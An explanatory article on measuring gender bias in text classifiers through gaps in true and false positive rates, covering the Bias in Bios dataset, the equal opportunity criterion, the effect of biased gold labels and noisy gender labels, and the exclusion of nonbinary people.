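# Measuring gender bias in text classifiers by comparing error rates for women and men

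## What a performance gap is and how the standard test case was built

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. It may sort comments into toxic and harmless ones, or biographies by the occupation of the person they describe. A classifier may make more mistakes, or different ones, on texts about women than on texts about men. A tester can check for this by computing the same performance measure separately on examples about women and examples about men. The performance gap is the score for women minus the score for men.

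For a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies, the performance gap for surgeons is the percentage of female surgeons it labels correctly minus the percentage of male surgeons it labels correctly. In an invented example, a classifier correctly labels 60 of 100 female surgeons and 75 of 100 male surgeons, so the gap is 60% minus 75%, or −15 percentage points. The minus sign means that the classifier misses female surgeons more often than male ones.

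### Four outcomes, counted by class and by gender

A classifier's answer to a yes/no question such as "Is this person a surgeon?" has four possible outcomes. The tester identifies the outcome by comparing the answer with the gold label, which is the answer that counts as correct.

| | Classifier answers "surgeon" | Classifier answers something else |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label is surgeon | True positive | False negative |
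| Gold label is another occupation | False positive | True negative |

"Positive" here means only that the answer was yes, which can be good or bad for the person depending on the task. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan point out in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that this often causes confusion. In hiring, a false negative denies someone an opportunity, but in lending the positive class is commonly default, so a false positive hurts an applicant who would have repaid.

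We can calculate two rates from the table. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of actual surgeons whom the classifier labels "surgeon". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of everyone else whom it labels "surgeon". Accuracy is a poor substitute for either, because a program can be almost always right and still be useless. The textbook's example is a program that predicts no fatal traffic accident for anyone.

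An occupation classifier chooses among many classes, so the tester treats its output as a yes/no answer for each class, with all other classes counted as "no". Programmers call this one-vs-rest. The documentation for *multilabel_confusion_matrix*, a function in the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, gives an example with three cats, two ants and a bird. The classifier gets both ants and two of the cats right, but labels the third cat an ant and the bird a cat. For the class "cat", that makes two true positives, one false negative (the cat labeled an ant), one false positive (the bird) and two true negatives (the ants). Every mistake affects the counts for two classes, so the cat labeled an ant is also a false positive for "ant". Likewise, labeling a surgeon a physician lowers the TPR for surgeons and raises the FPR for physicians.

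The last step is to do this counting separately for each gender. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, a guide to a Python library for fairness testing, centres on such "disaggregated metrics", and its example compares the errors for men, women and nonbinary people. With 28 occupations and two genders, the tester gets 56 tables of four counts each, and 28 gaps for every measure.

### How De-Arteaga and colleagues built Bias in Bios

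The number 28 comes from the standard dataset for this test. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) examines what might go wrong when recruiters use machine learning to identify people's occupations. Recruiters often do this by hand, browsing candidates' websites. If they relied on an automatic tool that overlooks women in some occupations, they would overlook those women too.

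The team took its texts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with two capitalised words, as a name does, followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the US government's Standard Occupational Classification. In a small part of the archive, they counted how often each occupation appeared and kept the 28 most common, merging a few (an economics professor became a professor). Then they searched for those 28 in sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018. They removed duplicates, treating two biographies as the same if the first name, last name and occupation matched and the middle names did not conflict. That left 397,340 biographies, with a median length of 72 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and a maximum of 194.

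Each biography contains its own gold label. The first sentence names the occupation, so the researchers could take the label from it and then hide that sentence from the classifier. In their hypothetical example, a biography opens "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse." The classifier sees only the text that follows, which starts with "She graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998" and goes on to describe her experience in areas including patient support and diabetes. From this it must predict "nurse". This method avoided labelling hundreds of thousands of texts by hand, but the label records what a web page called someone, which may not fully describe their work.

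The gender labels came from pronouns, since English biographies usually refer to their subject in the third person, as "she" or "he". Microsoft, which hosts the code for rebuilding the dataset, describes the gender field as binary "for simplicity", and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that a binary scheme erases people who do not fit it. They think the subjects probably chose the pronouns themselves, since people often write their own biographies, but they cannot be sure who wrote any given one. The pronouns stay in the text, as do first names after the opening sentence, so a classifier can use them. For some experiments, the team therefore made a second, "scrubbed" version by deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs".

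They set aside 65% of the biographies (258,370) for training classifiers, 10% (39,635) for validation, or checking models during development, and 25% (99,335) for testing, with the same mix of occupations in each part. The test part had to be large because some groups, defined by occupation and gender, are very small. The dataset has 118,400 professors but only 1,406 rappers, so about 350 rappers land in the test part. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) report in *Choose Your Lenses* that 9.69% of the dataset's rappers are women, which leaves about 34 female rappers for estimating a TPR.

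Microsoft estimates that rebuilding the dataset takes about four days on a machine with 64 processor cores, so ready-made copies are useful. One of them, LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, is slightly smaller, with 396,189 biographies, of which 46.1% are about women. None of these versions is a sample of the workforce. De-Arteaga and colleagues concede this but think it unlikely to undermine their findings. That seems right for their question, whether a classifier treats the women and men in the data alike, but less so for a claim about surgeons in general.

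### Three kinds of bias measure

Counting errors against gold labels is only one of the things that researchers call measuring gender bias. Orgad and Belinkov sort the measures into three groups:

- Extrinsic performance measures score a model's output against gold labels and compare the scores across genders. The TPR gap belongs here.
- Extrinsic prediction measures compare the outputs themselves and use no gold labels. A tester might compare the probabilities that a language model gives to "he is an engineer" and "she is an engineer".
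- Intrinsic measures examine the model's internal representations and involve no task at all. A well-known one is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Language models represent words as lists of numbers, which one can picture as points in space, and WEAT checks whether words like "career" lie closer to male names and words like "family" closer to female ones.

Orgad and Belinkov argue for the performance measures with the example of a program that filters CVs. If its TPR is higher for men, it picks a larger share of the qualified men than of the qualified women, so qualified women lose out. By contrast, it is unclear how any actual person is affected if WEAT shows that "career" is nearer to male names. Yet a third of the 36 papers they reviewed on reducing gender bias reported only intrinsic measures such as WEAT.

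Prediction measures stay closer to the task, but they can make a model look fairer because it makes more errors, as happens with Bias in Bios. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), 16 open language models choose among the 28 occupations, and the gap is the total variation distance between the answers for women and the answers for men. This is the share of the women's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. SmolLM2-1.7B has a gap of 13.3% and an accuracy of 28.7%, while Qwen2.5-0.5B has a gap of 28.3% and an accuracy of 47.1%. Even a classifier with no errors would have a gap, because in this dataset a far larger share of the women than of the men are nurses, and a far larger share of the men are surgeons. LabHC's figures for the size of each occupation, combined with Orgad and Belinkov's for the share of women in it, imply that this gap would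 be about 23%. SmolLM2-1.7B falls below that because of its errors, so its smaller gap is not evidence that it is fairer. The TPR gap does not have this problem, since a classifier without errors has a TPR of 100% for both women and men.

A narrower comparison helps somewhat. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers only people whose true occupation is in one sector and checks whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigns a particular occupation in that sector to men and women at different rates. But if a sector held both nurses and surgeons, a classifier that made no mistakes would still fail the check, because the shares of women and men in each job differ.

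Intrinsic measures are a useful shortcut only if they predict how a model behaves on a task, and the older evidence suggests they often don't. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT with performance gaps for several tasks and languages, and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) reported a similar failure for tests of gender and occupation that lack a realistic context. Using such tests to pick the least biased of seven language models worked no better than chance at finding the one that was least biased when writing things like bedtime stories.

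Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, suspected that some of the earlier results came from using mismatched measures. They applied the same measure to four language models before and after prompting, on a task where the model decides which of two people a pronoun refers to. The biases for individual occupations before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher. This is good evidence that prompting leaves a model's biases largely unchanged. It offers little support for WEAT, because their "intrinsic" measure is based on which words the model would produce next on the same sentences, and Orgad and Belinkov would classify that as a measure of predictions.

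Newer evidence points the other way, though it concerns social class. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, gave eight recent models Chilean surnames that signal an elite or an ordinary background. Seven of the eight linked the elite names to high status more strongly than the ordinary ones. When the models scored otherwise identical candidates, five treated the two sets of names as practically equal, and the strength of the link did not reliably predict the effect on decisions. The correlation was 0.20, and with only eight models it could easily be higher or lower. Someone who wants to know how a classifier treats women is still better off testing it on its own task.

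### Equal opportunity

The TPR gap measures how far a classifier is from equal opportunity, a fairness condition that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) define in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A yes/no classifier satisfies it when its true positive rate is the same for every group. In their loan example, among people who would repay, the same share of each group should get a loan. The condition does not restrict decisions about people who would default. Equalized odds, a stricter condition in the same paper, also requires equal false positive rates.

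Hardt and colleagues offered these as alternatives to demographic parity, which requires that every group receive the same share of yes answers, regardless of the correct answers for its members. They objected that a lender could comply by choosing qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages matched. They also objected that demographic parity rules out the perfect classifier when groups differ in how often they repay. The SmolLM2-1.7B example above shows the same problem from the other side.

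De-Arteaga and colleagues describe their TPR gap as "closely related" to equal opportunity. The cautious wording is apt, because Hardt and colleagues were thinking of an outcome that people want, such as a loan, a college place or a promotion. An occupation label is an advantage only in some contexts, such as when somebody is looking for surgeons and a surgeon is labeled "surgeon". There are also 28 labels, so equal opportunity becomes 28 separate conditions, and a classifier may meet the condition for poets but fail it for surgeons.

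A tester can check any of them with only the predictions, the gold labels and the genders, so outsiders can test a system whose workings a company keeps secret. But Hardt and colleagues show that two situations can produce exactly the same numbers even when they have different causes and might call for different judgements about fairness.

Recent papers use different names for the TPR gap. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports TPR gaps on Bias in Bios as the "Equality of Opportunity GAP", and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), which also has language models read the biographies, uses "Gap-TPR". *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) applies equal opportunity to predicting housing placements. It reports the absolute difference between each group's TPR and the overall TPR, which shows how far women are from the overall rate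 but not whether they are above or below it.

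## Choosing the gold labels, which decide what counts as harm

Whether a performance gap is a sign of harm depends on what the gold labels record. A hypothetical CV filter screens 100 women and 100 men, and 50 of each are qualified for the job. It passes 30 of the qualified women, 40 of the qualified men and nobody else. If the gold label is "is qualified", the TPR is 60% for women and 80% for men, a gap of −20 percentage points.

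Now suppose nobody recorded who was qualified, and the tester has only the company's hiring records. Recruiters hired exactly the 30 women and 40 men whom the filter passes. With the gold label "was hired in the past", the TPR is 100% for both women and men, and the gap is zero. The filter and the applicants haven't changed, but the 20 qualified women and 10 qualified men whom the recruiters turned down now count as correct rejections.

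Using hiring records as the gold labels would even make a fairer filter look worse. Suppose a new version passes 40 qualified women and 40 qualified men. The TPR gap disappears if the gold label is "is qualified". But if the label is "was hired in the past", the ten extra women count as false positives, so the FPR is 10 out of 70 (14%) for women and zero for men. A tester who had only the hiring records might well keep the old version.

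### What an error means under different labels

Some gold labels record a fact, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, so an error means that the prediction was false. But an easily recorded fact is often a substitute for one that is hard to record. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) discusses tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can observe all crimes, so the people who build and test these tools use arrests. For drug offences, arrests are a poor substitute. The paper cites surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

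Other labels record a past decision, like the hiring records above or the urgency level a nurse gave a patient. An error then means the classifier departed from that decision, which may be an improvement. For tasks such as detecting toxic comments, the label is usually one annotator's judgement or the majority view of several, so an error means the classifier disagreed with those particular people.

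The labels in Bias in Bios are descriptions, often self-descriptions. When a classifier misses a female surgeon, it has failed to predict the occupation stated in the first sentence of her biography from the rest of the text. A negative TPR gap for surgeons is therefore not evidence that the classifier underrates women's surgical skill. Descriptions may also differ by gender. If a woman calls herself a teacher and a man in the same post calls himself a professor, a classifier that predicts "professor" for both is marked wrong only for the woman.

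### Which error hurts whom

Orgad and Belinkov mention two kinds of harm that performance gaps can help measure. Allocational harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, and representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group negatively or ignores it. To know which harm a gap measures and who suffers it, we need to look at false positives and false negatives separately for each task.

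| Task and positive class | False negative | False positive |
|---|---|---|
| CV screening: "qualified" | A qualified candidate loses a chance at the job | An unqualified candidate takes up an interview, perhaps in someone else's place |
| Abuse detection: "abusive" | The target and other readers see the abuse | The platform hides a harmless comment, which hurts its author |
| Medical triage: "urgent" | A patient who needs care quickly has to wait | A less urgent patient goes first and others wait longer |

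In CV screening and triage, a false negative harms the person the text describes, so a negative TPR gap is bad for women. Abuse detection is more complicated because a comment's author, its target and the people it mentions can all be different. A lower TPR on abuse aimed at women leaves women exposed to more of it. A higher FPR on comments that mention women makes it harder for everyone, including women, to talk about women. A tester therefore has to define a "female example" before they can interpret the gap.

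Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, found the FPR problem in small neural networks of that time. They trained their classifiers on 18,000 tweets, a third of them labeled sexist, and the classifiers could label "You are a good woman" as sexist. The dataset's creators had searched for terms such as "feminazi", so words for women appeared often in sexist tweets and too rarely in harmless ones. Test tweets from the same source had the same skew, so a classifier could treat the word "woman" as a sign of sexism and still score well.

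To get around this, Park and colleagues generated 576 pairs of sentences that differed only in the gender word, using templates such as "I hate (identity term)". The templates combined gender words with offensive or inoffensive ones, so the gold label did not depend on how people had labeled the tweets. The team added up the distances between each gender's FPR and the overall FPR. With only two genders, this sum equals the size of the FPR gap. The gap was 26 percentage points for one network, which was biased against sentences with female words. It was 2 points for the same type of network trained on 60,000 tweets that crowd workers had labeled for abuse in general.

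Even with dependable labels, a platform must choose which error to reduce. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, suggest that a platform hoping for a diverse discussion should find out why people with under-represented views leave. False positives matter more if they leave because moderators delete too much, while false negatives matter more if they leave because of comments they find offensive.

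### Whose judgement of abuse to use

Binns and colleagues also tested whether the annotators' gender affects the results. They used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which crowd workers had rated for toxicity, ten workers per comment. They trained ten simple classifiers on women's ratings, ten on men's and ten on a mixture, and then scored all of them on new comments against women's ratings and against men's. "Female" and "male" here describe the people who supplied the labels, whoever wrote the comments. These were the TPRs:

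| | Against women's labels | Against men's labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on women's labels | 43% | 47% | −4 points |
| Trained on men's labels | 42% | 46% | −4 points |

Switching the training labels from men's to women's made a difference of one point, while switching the gold labels made a difference of four, so training on women's labels did not solve the problem. One possible reason is that the women's labels were noisier, and no classifier can match noisy labels very well. Women agreed with each other slightly less than men did (0.468 against 0.494 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Women were also only 28.6% of the workers, against 55.6% for men, so a comment's "female" label often rested on fewer opinions.

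The paper says the classifiers made more false positives when measured against women's judgements. This seems inconsistent with its own figures, which show similar true negative rates for both sets of labels. The difference is in the toxic comments the classifiers missed. Binns and colleagues also say they did not set out to draw general conclusions about gender and offence.

On average, the women in that study rated comments as slightly less toxic than the men did. Newer data on posts that target women show a similar pattern. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including women. The posts came from a collection of synthetic toxic language, and many were shown with surrounding conversation written by a language model. Three members of the targeted group and three non-members rated each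 post, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. The researchers call it "missed harm" when non-members overlook something that members find toxic, and "amplified harm" when non-members object to something that members consider harmless. For posts about women, amplified harm was more common than missed harm.

The choice of gold labels can change the sign of a gap. Suppose most annotators are men, and a classifier learns to flag the posts about women that they object to. These flags are true positives under the men's labels, but some become false positives under women's labels, which raises the FPR on posts about women. Suvarna and colleagues use the targeted group's labels as gold. Existing moderation systems averaged only 63.6% accuracy against these labels across the eight groups.

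There is a good argument for their choice, since members of a group are the ones hurt by abuse of that group. But the choice does not produce a single correct answer, because people of the same gender disagree too. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, gave annotators psychological surveys and found that their attitudes affected how well language models could predict their labels. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses a set of English tweets labelled by 348 annotators. The share of tweets that each annotator called sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93.0%. Different groups of annotators read different tweets, which may explain some of the range, but probably not all of it.

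Annotators can disagree without skewing the final labels in one direction. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) describes cases in which annotators often disagreed about hate speech but their differences cancelled out. In other cases the differences did not cancel out, and whether a group of annotators over- or underestimated hate depended on the target. A tester therefore needs to check whether women label more strictly or more leniently than men on the kind of text in question, not just overall.

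When annotators disagree, the majority label is usually taken as correct, and this choice can affect which system looks best. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes a 2023 competition in detecting sexist tweets, in which six annotators, chosen to vary in gender and age, labeled each tweet. The organisers scored the systems against the majority label and again against the full spread of labels. The system that won on the majority label came 14th to 16th on the full spread. A dataset that keeps every annotator's label and gender at least lets a tester compute the error-rate gap both ways.

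### When the labels are wrong more often for one gender

For some tasks there is a correct answer, but the labels get it wrong more often for women than for men. In the CV example, the recruiters overlooked 20 of the 50 qualified women (40%) and 10 of the 50 qualified men (20%). We can call these people hidden positives, because they belong to the class but their labels put them outside it. As long as the labels make no mistakes in the other direction, the true TPR is a weighted average:

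true TPR = (1 − *m*) × (share of recorded positives that the classifier passes) + *m* × (share of hidden positives that it passes)

Here *m* is the share of true positives that the labels miss. The first share is the TPR that the tester computes from the labels. The tester cannot compute the second, so the result depends on what the tester assumes about it.

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, consider the case where some qualified members of a disadvantaged group, chosen at random, are labeled unqualified. These mislabeled people resemble the group's correctly labeled qualified members, so the classifier accepts the same share of both. The true positive rate measured against these labels is therefore correct, but the false positive rate is too high, because the mislabeled people are counted as negatives and the classifier accepts a larger share of them than of the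 truly unqualified.

They analyze a firm that sets a cut-off score for each group to earn as much as possible while meeting a fairness condition, using only the faulty labels. If the condition is equal TPRs or demographic parity, the firm's decisions still meet it when scored against the correct labels. If the condition is equal FPRs, they do not, and equalized odds can fail for the same reason. The firm also sets its cut-offs too high, so it accepts too few people from both groups.

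The result changes if the labels wrongly favor the advantaged group, for example by recording some unqualified men as qualified. Demographic parity and equal FPRs still hold, but equal TPRs in general do not. Experiments on credit and income data mostly agreed with the theory. In one credit dataset, equal TPRs held even with this second type of error, partly because the advantaged group had few unqualified members to mislabel.

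These findings are a reason to prefer the TPR gap when some qualified women are labelled as unqualified, but only if those labelling errors are random. In the CV example they are not random, because the filter rejects exactly the women whom the recruiters rejected, as a filter trained on the recruiters' decisions might well do. The recorded TPR gap is therefore zero, while the true gap is −20 points.

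Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, have a formula for this situation. They assume that a classifier trained on faulty labels has no information about the truth beyond those labels. It then treats hidden positives like everyone else with a negative label, so it passes them at the recorded FPR:

true TPR = (1 − *m*) × recorded TPR + *m* × recorded FPR

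For women in the CV example, this gives 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 0% = 60%. For men it gives 80%. The tester can thus recover the true gap of −20 points from the hiring records, given an estimate of how many qualified women and men the recruiters overlooked. The formula also has an uncomfortable consequence. If the recorded TPRs are equal for women and men, and so are the recorded FPRs, then the size of the true TPR gap is

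(recorded TPR − recorded FPR) × (difference between the two values of *m*)

The better a classifier reproduces the biased labels, the larger the first factor becomes, and the larger the gap that the recorded figures hide.

The assumption behind the formula is strong, though, because a CV contains evidence of someone's qualifications even if the label is wrong. The assumption fails in one of the paper's examples, where all the labels for group A are correct and a quarter of those for group B are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over all types of people and in both directions. The classifier's recorded TPR is 50% for both groups. Against the correct labels, it is 50% for A and 67% for B. The formula would give 42% for B, which is lower than A's TPR when the true figure is higher.

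A more cautious approach assumes only how many hidden positives there are. Fogliato and colleagues use this approach to derive the highest and lowest values the true rates could have. In another invented example, the labels for men are right. Recruiters hired 40 men, and the filter passes 30 of them (75%). They hired 30 women, and the filter passes 24 of them (80%). The recorded gap is +5 points, in women's favour. The filter also passes 20 women whom the recruiters rejected.

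Suppose the recruiters overlooked 20 qualified women. If the filter passes none of them, the true TPR for women is 24 out of 50, or 48%. If it passes all of them, the true TPR is 44 out of 50, or 88%. The true gap could be anything from −27 to +13 points, and it is negative if the filter passes 13 or fewer of the 20. In general, the true TPR is lower than the recorded one when the classifier passes a smaller share of the hidden positives than of the recorded ones. Fogliato and colleagues think this is more likely in practice.

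Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica had reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for white ones. A popular reply was that different rates of reoffending might explain these gaps. The researchers considered a case in which the true rates were equal and the data differed because some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. These uncaught reoffenders would have to make up 12% of the white defendants. Under most assumptions about how COMPAS had scored them, the gaps in error rates were larger than the ones ProPublica had found.

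### Triage labels that may contain the bias

Hospitals are beginning to try out language models for triage, where the best available gold label comes from the people whose bias is in question. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five language models on 9,368 short case descriptions from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The complaints, vital signs and medications were real, but the first names were invented. The models rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The gold label was the level a human had given the real patient at triage.

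Young and Matthews count a patient as undertriaged if the model gives a higher number, meaning less urgent, than the human did. Their undertriage gap is the rate for women minus the rate for men, so a positive gap is bad for women. They use "undertriage" because it is the standard term, but they stress that they are measuring disagreement with a reference, not what happened to the patient. They cite evidence that human triage is itself biased against women. If staff rated women with heart attacks as less urgent than they were, a model that copied the staff would have no gap, and a model that rated these women correctly would appear to overstate their urgency.

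For this reason they relied mainly on a test that needs no gold labels. They changed the gender and first name in 9,346 of the cases and checked whether the model's answer changed. The answer changed in 9.9% of cases for GPT-4.1-Nano, the steadiest of the five models, and in 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Random variation probably explains little of this, at least for Gemini-3-Flash. Its answers changed in 11.7% of the swapped cases, but in only 0.4% when the researchers gave it identical cases twice.

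The direction of the changes varied by model. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent about twice as often as the male version. For chest pain, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 cases and the man as less urgent in 10. Gemini-3-Flash showed a smaller difference in the same direction. GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2 were close to even. Nemotron-3-Super, which changed its answers most often, rated the male version as less urgent slightly more often than the female version.

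These results are good evidence that gender affects the answers, but they do not show which answer was right. DeepSeek-V3.1 may be underrating women with chest pain or overrating men, so Young and Matthews say that their figures are not estimates of clinical harm. They also compared the models' answers with another label, whether the patient was admitted to hospital. Among patients whom DeepSeek-V3.1 had placed at the same level, admission rates for women and men never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3.1 was among the least biased of the five models, although it had the strongest bias against women in the swap test. But hospital staff decide whom to admit, so admission is not a neutral standard either.

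### Using biased labels anyway

Perfect labels are rare, so requiring them would leave many classifiers untested. Fogliato and colleagues propose reporting how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn the result. In the example with the +5 point gap, three overlooked women would reverse the sign if the filter passed none of them, because the share of qualified women it passed would fall to 24 out of 33, or 73%. Anyone who knows the company can then judge whether its recruiters might have overlooked three qualified women, which is easier than guessing the true gap.

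The method can also undermine a finding of bias. Using data from Pennsylvania, Fogliato and colleagues built a tool that seemed to overestimate the risk that white offenders would reoffend, because they were less likely to be rearrested than Black offenders with the same score. This difference would disappear if 6.9% of the white offenders who committed new crimes had avoided arrest. That seems plausible, given what is known about arrests for drug offences.

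A simpler check is to change some of the test labels and see how the results change. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random without changing their models. They mostly measured calibration error, the difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. In every dataset, it changed more for the smallest group than for the largest. This is a concern for results on the female rappers in Bias in Bios, where each of the roughly 34 test biographies accounts for about three percentage points of TPR. But random flips poorly simulate the labels of recruiters who overlook women in particular. A better test for that is to relabel only some of the rejected women as qualified and recompute the gap.

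Sensitivity analysis can give a range of results too wide to be useful. If 12% of white defendants are hidden positives, the probability that COMPAS ranks a random white reoffender above a random white non-reoffender could be anywhere from 51%, barely better than chance, to 84%. The method also assumes that each case has a correct label, but when women and men disagree about whether a comment is toxic, neither group's labels are necessarily wrong. The best a tester can do then is compute the gap under each set of labels, as Binns and colleagues did, and say whose judgement each figure depends on.

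## Building the test set: gender labels and the balance of women and men

To compare error rates by gender, a tester needs both a gold label and a gender label for every example. A wrong gender label puts an example in the wrong group, so a tester with perfect gold labels can still get the wrong gap. The tester also has to decide how many women and men to include in each class. This choice hardly affects the TPR gap, but it can reverse a result about precision (the share of the classifier's predictions for a class that are correct).

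### Whose gender, and in whose eyes

The person who wrote a text may not be the person it describes, as with abusive comments. The gender labels in Bias in Bios refer to the person described. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) studies people who post on a programming site and infers their gender from their user names. A classifier for reference letters could make more mistakes on letters by women, on letters about women, or on both.

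In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) took 550 sentences with gold labels of "fair" or "unfair", such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard". They rewrote each one with "you", "she", "he", "we" and so on, sometimes adding a phrase such as "as a woman". Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, the most accurate of the nine language models they tested, was right on 77.1% of first-person sentences, 73.9% of second-person ones and 76.8% of third-person ones. If a test set's female examples mostly address women while its male examples mostly describe men, accuracy would be lower for women even if gender made no difference.

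The tester must also decide which aspect of gender matters. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that this depends on the kind of discrimination. In CV screening, the relevant gender is the one a reader would infer from the name, while in an interview it is the one the interviewer sees. People may take a woman called Alex for a man on paper but for a woman in person. But to measure how a system treats people who identify as women, however others see them, the tester needs to know how they identify.

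### Where gender labels come from

Asking people is the best way to learn their gender identity, but it is often impractical. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* uses names instead, because its dataset is too large for a survey. *Bias in Bios* uses pronouns, which are a good substitute when a text is in the third person, but a CV or forum post rarely contains gendered pronouns that refer to its author.

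Names are easier to find but less reliable. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three commercial tools on 11,999 marathon runners from 137 countries who had reported their own gender. With unlabeled names counted as errors, the error rate was 4.8% for NamSor, 8.0% for genderize.io and 8.7% for Gender API. Gender API labeled 12.1% of the women as men and 4.7% of the men as women. All three tools did much worse on Asian runners than on European ones. NamSor's error rate was 12.8% for Asia and 0.4% for Europe. One reason is that a Chinese name typical of women and one typical of men can be written with different characters but look identical in Roman letters.

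A tester can keep only the labels that a tool assigns with high confidence. When Sebo and colleagues required 90% confidence from NamSor, errors among the remaining labels fell to 1.1%, but about a fifth of the runners no longer had a label. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, point out that labeling everyone distorts the results through systematic errors, while dropping unclear names distorts them by changing who is in the data. Some large studies of scientists leave out East Asian names altogether (*The Legibility Gap*, 2026), and a test set built that way cannot be used to measure a classifier's error rate for East Asian women.

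Human annotators make mistakes too. In the StackOverflow study, they disagreed with an automatic tool about 18 of the 44 user names that it had labeled female. The researchers looked into these 18 cases and found that the tool had been right in 9. If the question is about perceived gender, however, the annotators' impression is the right label, provided they resemble the people whose perception matters. For a test of CV screening, for example, Dong and Wang suggest surveying recruiters.

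Wrong gender labels usually make a gap look smaller, because they mix the two groups. If the mislabeled women and men are otherwise typical of their gender, then

measured TPR gap = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true TPR gap

where *a* is the share of the "women" who are really men and *b* is the share of the "men" who are really women. These shares can be large even if the tool is good. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 software engineers, of whom 158 are women, as in Bias in Bios, and a tool mislabels 5% of each gender. It labels 42 men as women and 8 women as men. About 192 people now have a female label, and 22% of them are men. If the true gap is −15 percentage points, the measured gap is about −12.

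The formula fails if the classifier also reads names. It may treat a woman with a typically male name as it treats men, in which case she is not typical of the women in the test set. But in a test of how the classifier treats people with male-sounding names, "male" is the right label for her.

Dong and Wang recommend using a tool's probabilities without rounding them to "female" or "male". Someone whose name is 60% likely to be female then counts as 0.6 of a woman and 0.4 of a man. They report that these estimates come closer to results from self-reported gender, as long as the probabilities are accurate.

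### People whom a two-gender comparison leaves out

A comparison of women and men cannot show how a classifier treats nonbinary people. Guessing gender from names makes this worse, since most tools output only "female" or "male". Gautam and colleagues note that these tools' error rate for nonbinary people is therefore almost always 100%. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) combines survey answers, names and the impressions of human coders to label 5,670 computer science faculty. In the automatic part of this process, only the coders can assign a nonbinary label, and they would probably never see a nonbinary professor who skipped the survey and has a typically male name.

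Dong and Wang conclude that inferred gender labels can be valid for measuring discrimination against women, but not discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people. They also object that guessing someone's gender, even correctly, undermines that person's right to define it. They would allow inferred labels only for measuring discrimination, and only when there is no reasonable alternative, such as matching records to a source where people stated their gender.

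A test with only two genders can miss a larger gap than the one it measures. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, Grok 4 was right on 76.6% of sentences marked as being about women, 74.6% of those about men and 73.7% of those about nonbinary people. The 2-point gap between women and men could be due to chance, but the 2.9-point gap between women and nonbinary people probably is not. The differences were larger for several models from before 2025. Llama 3.1 8B scored 9.3 points lower for nonbinary people than for women and 8.0 points lower than for men, so a test with only women and men would have shown a gap of about one point for that model. Some of the difference for nonbinary people may come from awkward wording, because the nonbinary version of "She deserves a raise" begins "They, a non-binary person, deserve".

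With three or more groups, a tester can choose one as a reference and subtract its TPR from each of the others. This works as long as the report names the reference group, since "nonbinary minus male" and "nonbinary minus female" may have opposite signs. Another option is a single score for all the groups. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, rewrote 100 maths problems with 11 sets of pronouns, including "they" and eight neopronouns (newer pronouns such as "xe"). They computed a model's accuracy for each set and combined the results:

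score = 1 / (1 + standard deviation of the accuracies / their mean)

A score of 1 means that accuracy is the same for every set of pronouns. But a model that solves 80% of the problems with ten sets and only 60% with the eleventh still scores 0.93. Readers also need the accuracy for each set, because the score does not show which set has lower accuracy.

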